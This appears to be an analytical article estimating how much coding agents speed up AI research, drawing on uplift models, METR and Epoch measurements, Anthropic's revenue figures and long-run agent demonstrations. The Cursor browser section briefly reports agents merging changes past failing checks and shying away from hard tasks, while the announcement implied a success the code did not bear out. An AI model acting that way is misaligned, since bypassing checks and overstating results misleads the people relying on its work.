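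If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two kinds of work, eightfold output implies speed-ups of about 23 and 2.8, and uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Kwa considers splits from 30% to 90% low-stakes work plausible, and across that range uplift stays above 2, between 2.33 and 2.66. However, Kwa assumed the cube root rather than deriving it from data.

### Ways the uplift could be below 2

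If β is one half, uplift falls to 2 when M falls to 4. Someone who doubts Kwa's result therefore needs to show that the eightfold count overstates the increase in useful code by at least a factor of two.

Agents may write longer code for the same work. In METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as a central value but calls it sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08, so longer code alone could lower the estimate to about 2.

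Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models don't seem much wordier, so the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times is mostly real. Even if everything up to 2.5 was padding, real output still rose 3.2 times, but taking the square root to estimate productivity gives a gain of only 1.8 times. Kwa also concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become more bloated.

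A more serious possibility is that much of the code does something new but not very useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of a project's task dependencies and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one sanity check, neither of which anyone would have written by hand. For a similar reason, METR (2026) surveyed AI use with separate questions about uplift in "speed" and in "value", meaning what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

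Kwa sets a lower bound on the value of such code. If an agent lets people write it at most 25 times faster, and they choose to spend an hour on it, that hour must be worth at least as much as an hour of writing core code by hand. Code that would have taken an hour to write by hand is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core coding. If half of the new output were worth only that much, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.2, and uplift to just above 2. The general model already allows for diminishing returns, so some of this discount would count them twice.

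Like the rest of the calculation, the floor also assumes that people choose well. But they may write code with agents because it is fun or because the company likes to see it. In the trial just mentioned, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa notes that inexperience explains part of that error and that Anthropic's staff aren't inexperienced.

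But if people spend their time badly, the argument against a low elasticity also fails. Kwa reasons that researchers wouldn't write eight times as much code if other work were a strict bottleneck. Someone convinced that other work is a strict bottleneck can instead conclude that most of the code is waste.

There is some evidence for a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents running interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees did, and that human attention now limits what the agents produce. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Human code review has become a bottleneck too. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divide their time. A large shift away from coding would point to a low elasticity, while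 a shift towards coding would point to a high one.

Two other explanations look weaker. One is that the average rose because occasional contributors stopped coding and dropped out of the count. But Wilmers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as each adopted new AI tools. The other is that AI greatly speeds up only a small class of trivial code. Kwa finds this implausible because people at these companies now write very little code of any kind by hand.

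On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one number, since "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output is up only about 2.5 times. Under Kwa's simple formula, that implies an uplift of 1.6, close to Redwood's guess.

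Rush also worries that the average may include contributors who build products rather than do research. If they account for most of the extra code, research has sped up less than the average suggests. Anthropic's published figures are consistent with an uplift anywhere from about 1.5 to 3, but hard to reconcile with one near 1, since almost seven eighths of the new output would then have to be padding or waste.

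### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Kwa's uplift of 2.5 doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that progress has not doubled, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Faster researchers with the same number of chips soon have more experiments waiting than they can run. Redwood Research estimates the pace of AI research as

pace = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

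Both factors are relative to some starting point. With computing power unchanged, a productivity uplift of 2.83 gives a pace of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times the starting pace. To double the starting pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

Even that overstates the effect on overall AI progress. In Redwood's model, about a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. An uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood is unsure of the exponents and says 0.3 or 0.7 for labour would also be somewhat plausible.

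Anthropic's view is far more conservative. The April system card estimates that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the uplift staff reported, or around 40-fold. For a 40-fold speed-up to produce only a doubling, the exponent on labour would have to be around 0.2. Redwood is very sceptical of this estimate and asks Anthropic to publish the model behind it or let outsiders review it. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a threshold. If the company overestimates how much uplift that takes, it may cross the threshold earlier than it expects.

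Newer evidence suggests that it is already close. In September Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling but referred to "early signs of potential acceleration", and warned that its indicators lag. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If these figures are right, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one.

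The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR bases its estimate on how fast the models improve rather than how much code people merge, so padding and waste can't inflate it.

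### An outside count at OpenAI

Anthropic's code is private, but OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository, so outsiders can measure what its engineers produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. It focused on 41 contributors with permission to change the main code.

Lines of code are a poor guide to effort, so Epoch estimated the hours of work in each pull request. It gave the description of the change and a sample of the code to three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work on that change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

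In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these working days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, which no unaided engineer could do in a day. A year later the share was 8.2%. The starting figure is shaky because it represents only two of 101 working days. The share was 0.7% and 1.0% in the next two quarters, then jumped to 5.1% at the start of 2026. Anthropic's count grew most steeply at the same time, from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level, which makes it less likely that either increase is a quirk of one company's records.

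Epoch's method builds on work by METR (2026), in which an AI judge compared 5,305 Claude Code sessions with the time seven METR staff spent on them. This gave time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times on those tasks. Epoch's judges had less information because they saw the finished changes but not the sessions. They agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The 24-hour line could therefore be quite inaccurate, although a constant error wouldn't by itself produce a rising trend.

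Epoch treats its numbers as an upper bound on the time AI saves, because the judges estimate how long it would take to reproduce exactly what the engineer merged, and an engineer without AI would have built something else. Suppose an agent adds a feature in 600 lines, with options nobody asked for, and the judges estimate it at 30 hours. An engineer working by hand might have written a 60-line version in 4 hours or decided the feature wasn't worth building. The agent then saved 4 hours or none, rather than 30. Code of little use inflates Epoch's estimate of hours saved, as it does Anthropic's count of lines.

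Days with 24 hours or more of estimated work are also exceptions. In the second quarter of 2026, about three quarters of the working days Epoch counted had less than 12 hours of estimated work, an amount a determined engineer could do without AI.

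## Revenue and user numbers

Counts of merged code mostly come from companies that build coding agents and would probably use their own products even if they were mediocre, whereas sales come from customers who could have spent the money on something else. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic alone was selling at a rate of $81 billion a year. But that figure covers everything the company sells, not just coding tools, and it is far more than Anthropic has ever earned in a year.

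### Figures for the coding products

Claude Code opened to the general public in May 2025, and by November its run-rate revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that the figure was over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Weekly users had also doubled in those six weeks, so the average user was paying about as much as before, and most of the growth came from new users.

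Later figures for Claude Code are estimates. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from June, still gave $2.5 billion "and growing", although Anthropic's total run-rate had more than tripled since February. Claude Code made up about 18% of that total in February. If Claude Code kept that share, its run-rate would have been about $14.5 billion of Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October. The share may have fallen, because Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. According to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), Cowork spread faster than Claude Code had at the same age.

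Other sellers publish different kinds of numbers. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, announced revenue run-rates, and Bloomberg reported a later one. Microsoft gives investors user counts for GitHub Copilot. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions, so it too tends to report users rather than sales.

| Product | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2025 | about $1 billion | run-rate revenue |
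| Claude Code | February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | run-rate revenue |
| Cursor | June 2025 | over $500 million | run-rate revenue |
| Cursor | November 2025 | over $1 billion | run-rate revenue |
| Cursor | early 2026 | about $2 billion | run-rate revenue, from a press report |
| GitHub Copilot | July 2025 | 20 million | everyone who had ever used it |
| GitHub Copilot | January 2026 | 4.7 million | paying subscribers |
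| Codex | February 2026 | over 1 million | developers in the past month |
| Codex | April 2026 | 3 million | users in a week |

The two Copilot figures show how much the definition matters. The 20 million includes anyone who tried Copilot once in 2022 and never opened it again. The 4.7 million counts paid subscriptions, so it is a better guide to how many people rely on Copilot, although an employer may be paying for subscriptions that nobody uses.

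The series of sales figures for Cursor has probably ended. SpaceX bought the company in 2026 and had renamed the product Grok Build by early December, so its sales are now part of a much larger business's accounts.

Adding up the sellers' revenue would also count some money twice. Cursor and Copilot pay Anthropic when their users choose Claude models, so part of a developer's payment to Cursor appears again in Anthropic's revenue. Because developers also use Claude through these products, Claude Code's figures leave out much of the coding that people do with Claude.

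### From one month's sales to a yearly rate

Anthropic has disclosed its formula for run-rate revenue to US regulators. As Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains, the company adds two products:

run-rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the result is roughly the company's revenue for a year if sales stayed the same. When sales are growing fast, it is much higher than the company's revenue over the past year.

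Suppose a company sells $100 million of software in January and its sales grow by 20% a month. In December it sells $743 million, which gives a run-rate of $8.9 billion. Its sales for the whole year come to just under $4 billion. For a monthly growth rate g, the gap is

run-rate ÷ the year's sales = 12g(1+g)^11 / [(1+g)^12 − 1]

The ratio of annualized run-rate to revenue over the previous twelve months is 2.25 at 20% monthly growth, 1.6 at 10% and 1.1 at 2%. A large gap between the two therefore doesn't suggest deception, but anyone who mistakes a run-rate for annual revenue will overestimate revenue most for the fastest-growing companies.

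Anthropic's 2025 figures show how much run-rate can differ from actual revenue. The company ended the year with a run-rate of $9 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). That was about twice its actual revenue for the year, which rose twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). As a forecast, the run-rate was too low, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

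Run-rates also magnify unusual months. Willison repeats an anonymous story from Axios about a company that forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in a month. If all of that was usage fees charged within one 28-day window, it added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run-rate.

### Sales through partners

Companies also differ in how they count sales made through another company. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, and Amazon keeps $15. A seller that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $15 of costs, while one that reports net revenue records $85. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its headline figures larger than those of competitors that report net.

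This difference caused a large correction in the autumn of 2026. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the figure was $20 billion too high by OpenAI's own method. According to its sources, the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

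Customers still spent the $20 billion that the correction removed, which is presumably about what the partners keep. Gross revenue is the better measure of how much buyers will pay to use AI, because it is closer to what they spend. It is also the fairer basis for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, nearly level with OpenAI's gross figure. Comparing it with OpenAI's net figure of $50 billion would put Anthropic far ahead. Neither total measures coding revenue alone, and much of OpenAI's comes from people who use ChatGPT for other things.

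### Zitron's doubts and Willison's reply

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter fiercely critical of the AI industry, argued in *Monologue*, a podcast episode from May, that Anthropic's reported revenues did not match a sworn statement by its finance chief (Zitron, 2026). According to *Where's Ed*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sets out his case, Anthropic told a court that its total revenue up to 9 March 2026 was "exceeding $5 billion", while it was telling the public that its annualised revenue was $19 billion. The post compares this to a lemonade stand that sells $10 of lemonade in July and boasts of a $120-a-year pace.

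Anthropic's figures of "exceeding $5 billion" and "$19 billion" can both be true, since the first is total revenue to date and the second is a run-rate. The company's later accounts show revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), and the twelvefold rise in 2025 implies a little under $0.4 billion for 2024. The total was therefore about $5 billion by the end of 2025, and the run-rates announced in early 2026 imply roughly $2.5 billion more by 9 March. "Exceeding $5 billion" was true but low, perhaps because the finance chief was relying on the accounts for the last full year. Still, Zitron had a point that such figures mislead, since someone who heard "$19 billion" might not have guessed that Anthropic had taken in less than half of that in its entire history.

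Anthropic had just announced a revenue run-rate above $47 billion and a $65 billion investment. On 29 May 2026, Willison (2026) replied to people who distrusted the numbers because they came from the company. He argued that lying to those investors would be securities fraud, and that Anthropic was even less likely to lie because the real numbers would come out when it filed to go public.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of that filing. On 20 October, before the public version was released, Scherer (2026) argued in *Block the IPO* that there was strong reason to distrust the company's financial information and that the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), should stop the share sale. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, where he works on policy for the bursting of an AI bubble.

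Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company added third-quarter results soon afterwards. If the earlier run-rates were accurate, each should be close to four times the revenue for its quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run-rates given for dates in or near the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion at the end of December |
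| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion in mid-February, $19 billion in early March |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $30 billion in early April, $47 billion in May |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | over $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

The first two revenue figures come from subtracting known quarters from longer periods. Most of the run-rates are Anthropic's own, but the July one comes from an unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The run-rates fit the quarterly revenue closely, and Willison's prediction has held up well. The claim that Anthropic made up its sales would now require false accounts, not just exaggerated announcements.

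However, fraud law deters false figures better than flattering ones. A company that chooses when to report its run-rate can wait for a good month. In *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, published in The Information, Peers complained that annualised figures were not quite what investors needed and that proper disclosure couldn't come soon enough. Even the filing carries a warning on its cover that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), no outside party has verified the data behind the run-rate.

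Zitron's doubts about profit have proved more accurate than his doubts about revenue. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, he mocked the certainty with which the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter, with revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Anthropic did better than that, with revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. But in the next quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

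### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $8.3 billion, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. An ordinary company seems unlikely to spend that much on agents for its own programmers, so some of the five are probably technology companies that build Claude into products they sell. If so, much of that money depends on whether those companies' customers find the products useful, which Anthropic's accounts can't show.

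Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Investment that Anthropic spends on computing inflates the cloud companies' sales, and critics of AI finance often point to such circular arrangements. This spending does not inflate Anthropic's own revenue, because its marketplace revenue comes from customers buying Claude.

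Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That would be roughly $2 billion in nine months. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts suspect much of this was distillation, in which a competitor queries a model an enormous number of times to train its own. Payments for distillation are real revenue, but the buyers were copying the agent's abilities rather than using them to build software. Their willingness to pay is still evidence that the model is useful.

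The rest of the customer base is broad. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers had paid at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had paid at least $1 million, and about 250 had paid at least $10 million. For all of this revenue to be worthless as evidence, thousands of firms would have to be making the same mistake, which can happen when firms copy each other.

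How much of the money is for coding is less clear. Rijo says the filing gives few concrete product figures, one of which is a claim about a new model's running cost. Users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, so a large share of business spending probably comes from programmers and from companies that build software on Claude. PitchBook considers Anthropic's dependence on coding a risk for investors, because Anthropic may not yet have enough other business to compensate if demand for agents in large companies levels off.

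### Paying for effort

The sales are real, and a substantial part of them is for coding. They would be stronger evidence of capability if customers paid for finished work, but most large customers pay for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Their bills depend on how much text the model processes, whether or not it succeeds.

Two agents could be given the bug that made the online shop reject discount codes. One finds the faulty line at once and fixes it with 200,000 tokens. The other searches the wrong files, breaks a test, repairs it and makes the same fix after a million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the first agent's maker earns $2 and the second's earns $10. The second agent's maker would also earn $10 if the agent used a million tokens and gave up without fixing the bug.

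Better agents can reduce revenue. According to Anthropic's filing, its model Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers had given it the same tasks, Anthropic's revenue from them would have fallen by about 40%, even though they got just as much done. To keep that revenue steady, customers would have had to assign about 67% more tasks.

Anthropic says its agents use more computing power than its other products. A firm that moves its programmers from a chatbot to an agent may see its bill multiply, even if the programmers get only a little more done. Revenue growth during a shift to agents therefore partly measures how much text the agents process.

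### Selling below cost

Subscriptions have a different problem, because a flat price may not cover the cost of heavy use. A developer might pay $200 a month and keep several agents running day and night, which costs the seller $600. The seller gains a very active user who may not stay as active at a price of $600. Such subsidies inflate user numbers more than revenue, because each subsidized user pays less than a full-price customer would.

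Anthropic's accounts suggest that subsidy mattered a great deal at first. Lorica reports that in early 2025, when Claude Code was new, the company took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08. The computing spending includes training new models, so by then customers as a group were paying far more than it cost to run the models for them.

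Zitron attributes the second quarter's profit to a discount from SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic. Fried puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month around that time. If SpaceX had charged nothing for the whole quarter, Anthropic's computing would have cost about $9.4 billion at full price instead of $5.6 billion. That would wipe out the operating profit but still be less than the $11.6 billion that customers paid. Some subscribers may well cost more than they pay, with other customers covering the loss, but underpricing can't account for most of Anthropic's sales in 2026.

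### Mandates and trial budgets

Employers can also create demand by requiring staff to use agents, as the pressure on staff at Google and Block suggests. If a company requires each of its 1,000 developers to use $10 worth of an agent every working day, the seller earns about $2.5 million a year regardless of what the agent achieves. Targets based on token counts are worse, because the easiest way to meet them is to give an agent a long, pointless job.

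Large companies can also afford to experiment for quite a while. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses in the third quarter. For a company that spends $20 billion a year, that is less than $20 million. Executives could easily approve such a sum out of curiosity or fear of falling behind. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin takes the low percentage as a sign that much more spending is still to come. He may be right, but at this level of spending, most of these companies have not yet had to decide whether agents are worth a serious part of their budget.

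Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering "its AI sticker shock phase". It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. The Bain survey covers AI in general, and a saving of less than 10% may still be worthwhile. The survey also doesn't test the decision of a company that buys agents to build more software, since such a company wouldn't expect lower costs.

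### Signs that buyers can judge

The months after this backlash were a modest test of the second premise in the argument from adoption, that firms can see the results. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no long commitments, so finance departments could have cut the spending quickly if most of it had been careless. Instead, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the next quarter, and its run-rate rose by another 14% in October. Some customers may have cut back, but growth from others more than offset any cuts.

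Growth did slow, from about 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, plausibly blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He says that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data, and says that usage dips in the summer. Customers who were only obeying a mandate would have had little reason to care which model was better.

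*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Buyers seem to switch to better models almost as soon as they are released, though part of this may be automatic, since sellers change the default model and retire old ones. Even a buyer who can tell which of two agents is better may not know whether either is worth the price. A developer notices within a day that one agent makes fewer mistakes, but it is much harder to tell whether the company ships more software as a result.

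Renewals would be better evidence, because a customer who renews has had time to learn whether the product works. There is little renewal data so far. Of the 11,900 customers that paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, at least 92% had not been paying that much a year earlier, so hardly any have been large customers long enough to reconsider.

It is also unclear whether existing customers are spending more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue and its number of large customers both rose about twelvefold in a year, and Claude Code's revenue and users had likewise both roughly doubled in early 2026. In the filing, a firm that goes from spending $20,000 a year to $150,000 appears as one more large customer, and so does a first-time buyer that spends $150,000. The existing customer has tried the product and wants more of it, while the new one may still be experimenting.

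### Numbers that would separate use from enthusiasm

Sellers could clear up much of this by reporting what each year's new customers spend later on. Suppose two sellers of coding agents both double their revenue from $100 million to $200 million:

| Seller | Revenue last year | This year, from last year's customers | This year, from new customers | Total this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
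| B | $100 million | $40 million | $160 million | $200 million |

Run-rate doesn't show whether customers spend more or less after they have used an agent. Suppose one seller's customers spend 50% more after a year, while another's cut their spending by 60% and new customers make up the difference. Both sellers could announce the same run-rate. To be useful evidence about coding agents, figures on existing customers' spending would have to cover the coding product alone and exclude customers who resell it. They would be more convincing if they also covered the period after a price rise or the end of a discount.

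Cost per useful result would be better evidence than token spending alone. A firm could divide its bill by the number of merged changes still in use three months later. If the bill triples while the number of such changes rises by a tenth, the extra spending is probably waste, or the agents are doing work that the measure misses. If spending rises while the cost of each lasting change falls, the growth is much harder to attribute to fashion.

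Mandates are the easiest to test, because an employer can drop the usage target and see whether developers keep using the agent. If use falls by 80% in the following month, the target was causing most of it. If use hardly changes, developers presumably find the agent useful, although they can be wrong about how much time it saves them.

The most persuasive customers would be those that measured an agent's effect before buying it. A firm might give an agent to half of its teams for six months, compare what the two halves released, and only then decide whether to pay for everyone to use it. One such purchase would be better evidence than a dozen by firms that bought licences for all their staff at once, because those firms had no teams without the agent to compare against.

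## Demonstrations of agents working alone for hours or days

Customers pay for coding agents whether or not they check every step, so sales aren't evidence of how much agents can do alone. Since early 2026, AI companies have tried to demonstrate this directly by giving agents a large project, leaving them to work for days and publishing the result. Outsiders have tested some of these results, and parts of them hold up well. But the companies' announcements tend to lead with the largest number available, which often isn't the most important one.

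### Four quantities that reports confuse

Reports of long runs mix up how long the agent ran, how long a skilled person would have needed, how long the agent went without human input, and whether anyone could use the result.

An agent's running time can differ greatly from the time a person would need for the same work. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. Anthropic says the work took Claude about two hours and would normally take two to three days. An agent can also run for a week on something a person would finish in an afternoon, or on something that never works.

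The best-known measure of what agents can do alone, the time horizon, concerns only human time. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 6.75 hours.

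*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives 27 hours as the highest figure for public models in METR's November update. This figure applies to newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its previous set.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one that is five times faster would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. Anthropic's essay on AI research blurs this distinction by saying METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. It also describes horizons as the length of task that models "reliably"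 complete, although they fail half the time at that length.

The people METR times are also new to the project, so they are slower than someone who knows the code. METR doesn't count many small tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The exact figures are uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling rate barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the newer tasks have the same weakness, a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*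 (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve, and that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026, Cursor announced that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. A browser has to interpret the code of any page on the web, and human teams need years to make a good one.

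In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains how Cursor got so many agents to share one project. In the first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, locking the file so that no two could take the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. A second design without locks was sturdier, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

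Cursor then divided the work into three roles:

- Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas.
- Workers each took one task, finished it and added the changes to the shared code, without coordinating with other workers.
- A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 6 million views and described a week-long run without human intervention.

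Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile the published code into a runnable program and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the programmer also went back through 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Agents had merged recent changes while the project's automatic checks were failing, and Cursor had supplied no instructions for building the browser. The programmer acknowledged that Cursor never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but argued that its post gave that impression.

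Cursor soon published a version that compiled, along with instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's, Willison (2026) describes following the instructions on 19 January and getting a working browser window. It displayed Google's home page legibly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them. Willison took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, and said he was very surprised to see something this capable so soon.

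Lin then discussed the project with Willison in a 47-minute recorded conversation. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) describes the browser as built by thousands of parallel agents, whereas Cursor had announced hundreds. Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

So embedding-shapes was right about the code Cursor had published, though the suggestion that it had never compiled was probably too strong. Cursor had posted a video of the browser, and a version that ran was available within days. The claim of "no human help" is a more lasting problem, because it covers the week of running but not the two failed designs before it or the "extensive experimentation" that Lin says went into the agents' instructions. It also needn't cover the repairs that followed the criticism.

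The critic, embedding-shapes, also replied by directing a single Codex agent to build another browser, which took three days and 20,000 lines. Willison (2026) tried it on his own website and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. He puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers may differ considerably in what else they can display, but the comparison suggests that Cursor's line count greatly overstates how hard the job was. It also suggests that one competent person steering an agent can replace a very large number of agents working without direction.

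Two less famous runs in Lin's post are arguably better evidence of useful work. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed automatic checks but still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made a video feature run 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code.

### Anthropic's C compiler

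Three weeks after the browser experiment, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a similar one with far fewer agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C over two weeks, for just under $20,000. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. This one can compile Linux, the operating system behind most web servers, for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

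The agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions. Sixteen agents running nonstop for two weeks would work 5,376 hours in total, so the average session can't have lasted much more than two and three quarter hours. That is still far longer than most turns in everyday use, but no agent worked for two weeks in a single session. A short program started a new session whenever one ended, and the agent in each new session had to work out the state of the project from notes and files that earlier sessions had left.

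Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he chose the task, found high-quality test suites, and wrote more tests as he noticed the agents' mistakes. He says most of his effort went into this environment. Near the end, new features kept breaking existing ones, so he set up automatic checks to stop agents from adding code that broke existing features.

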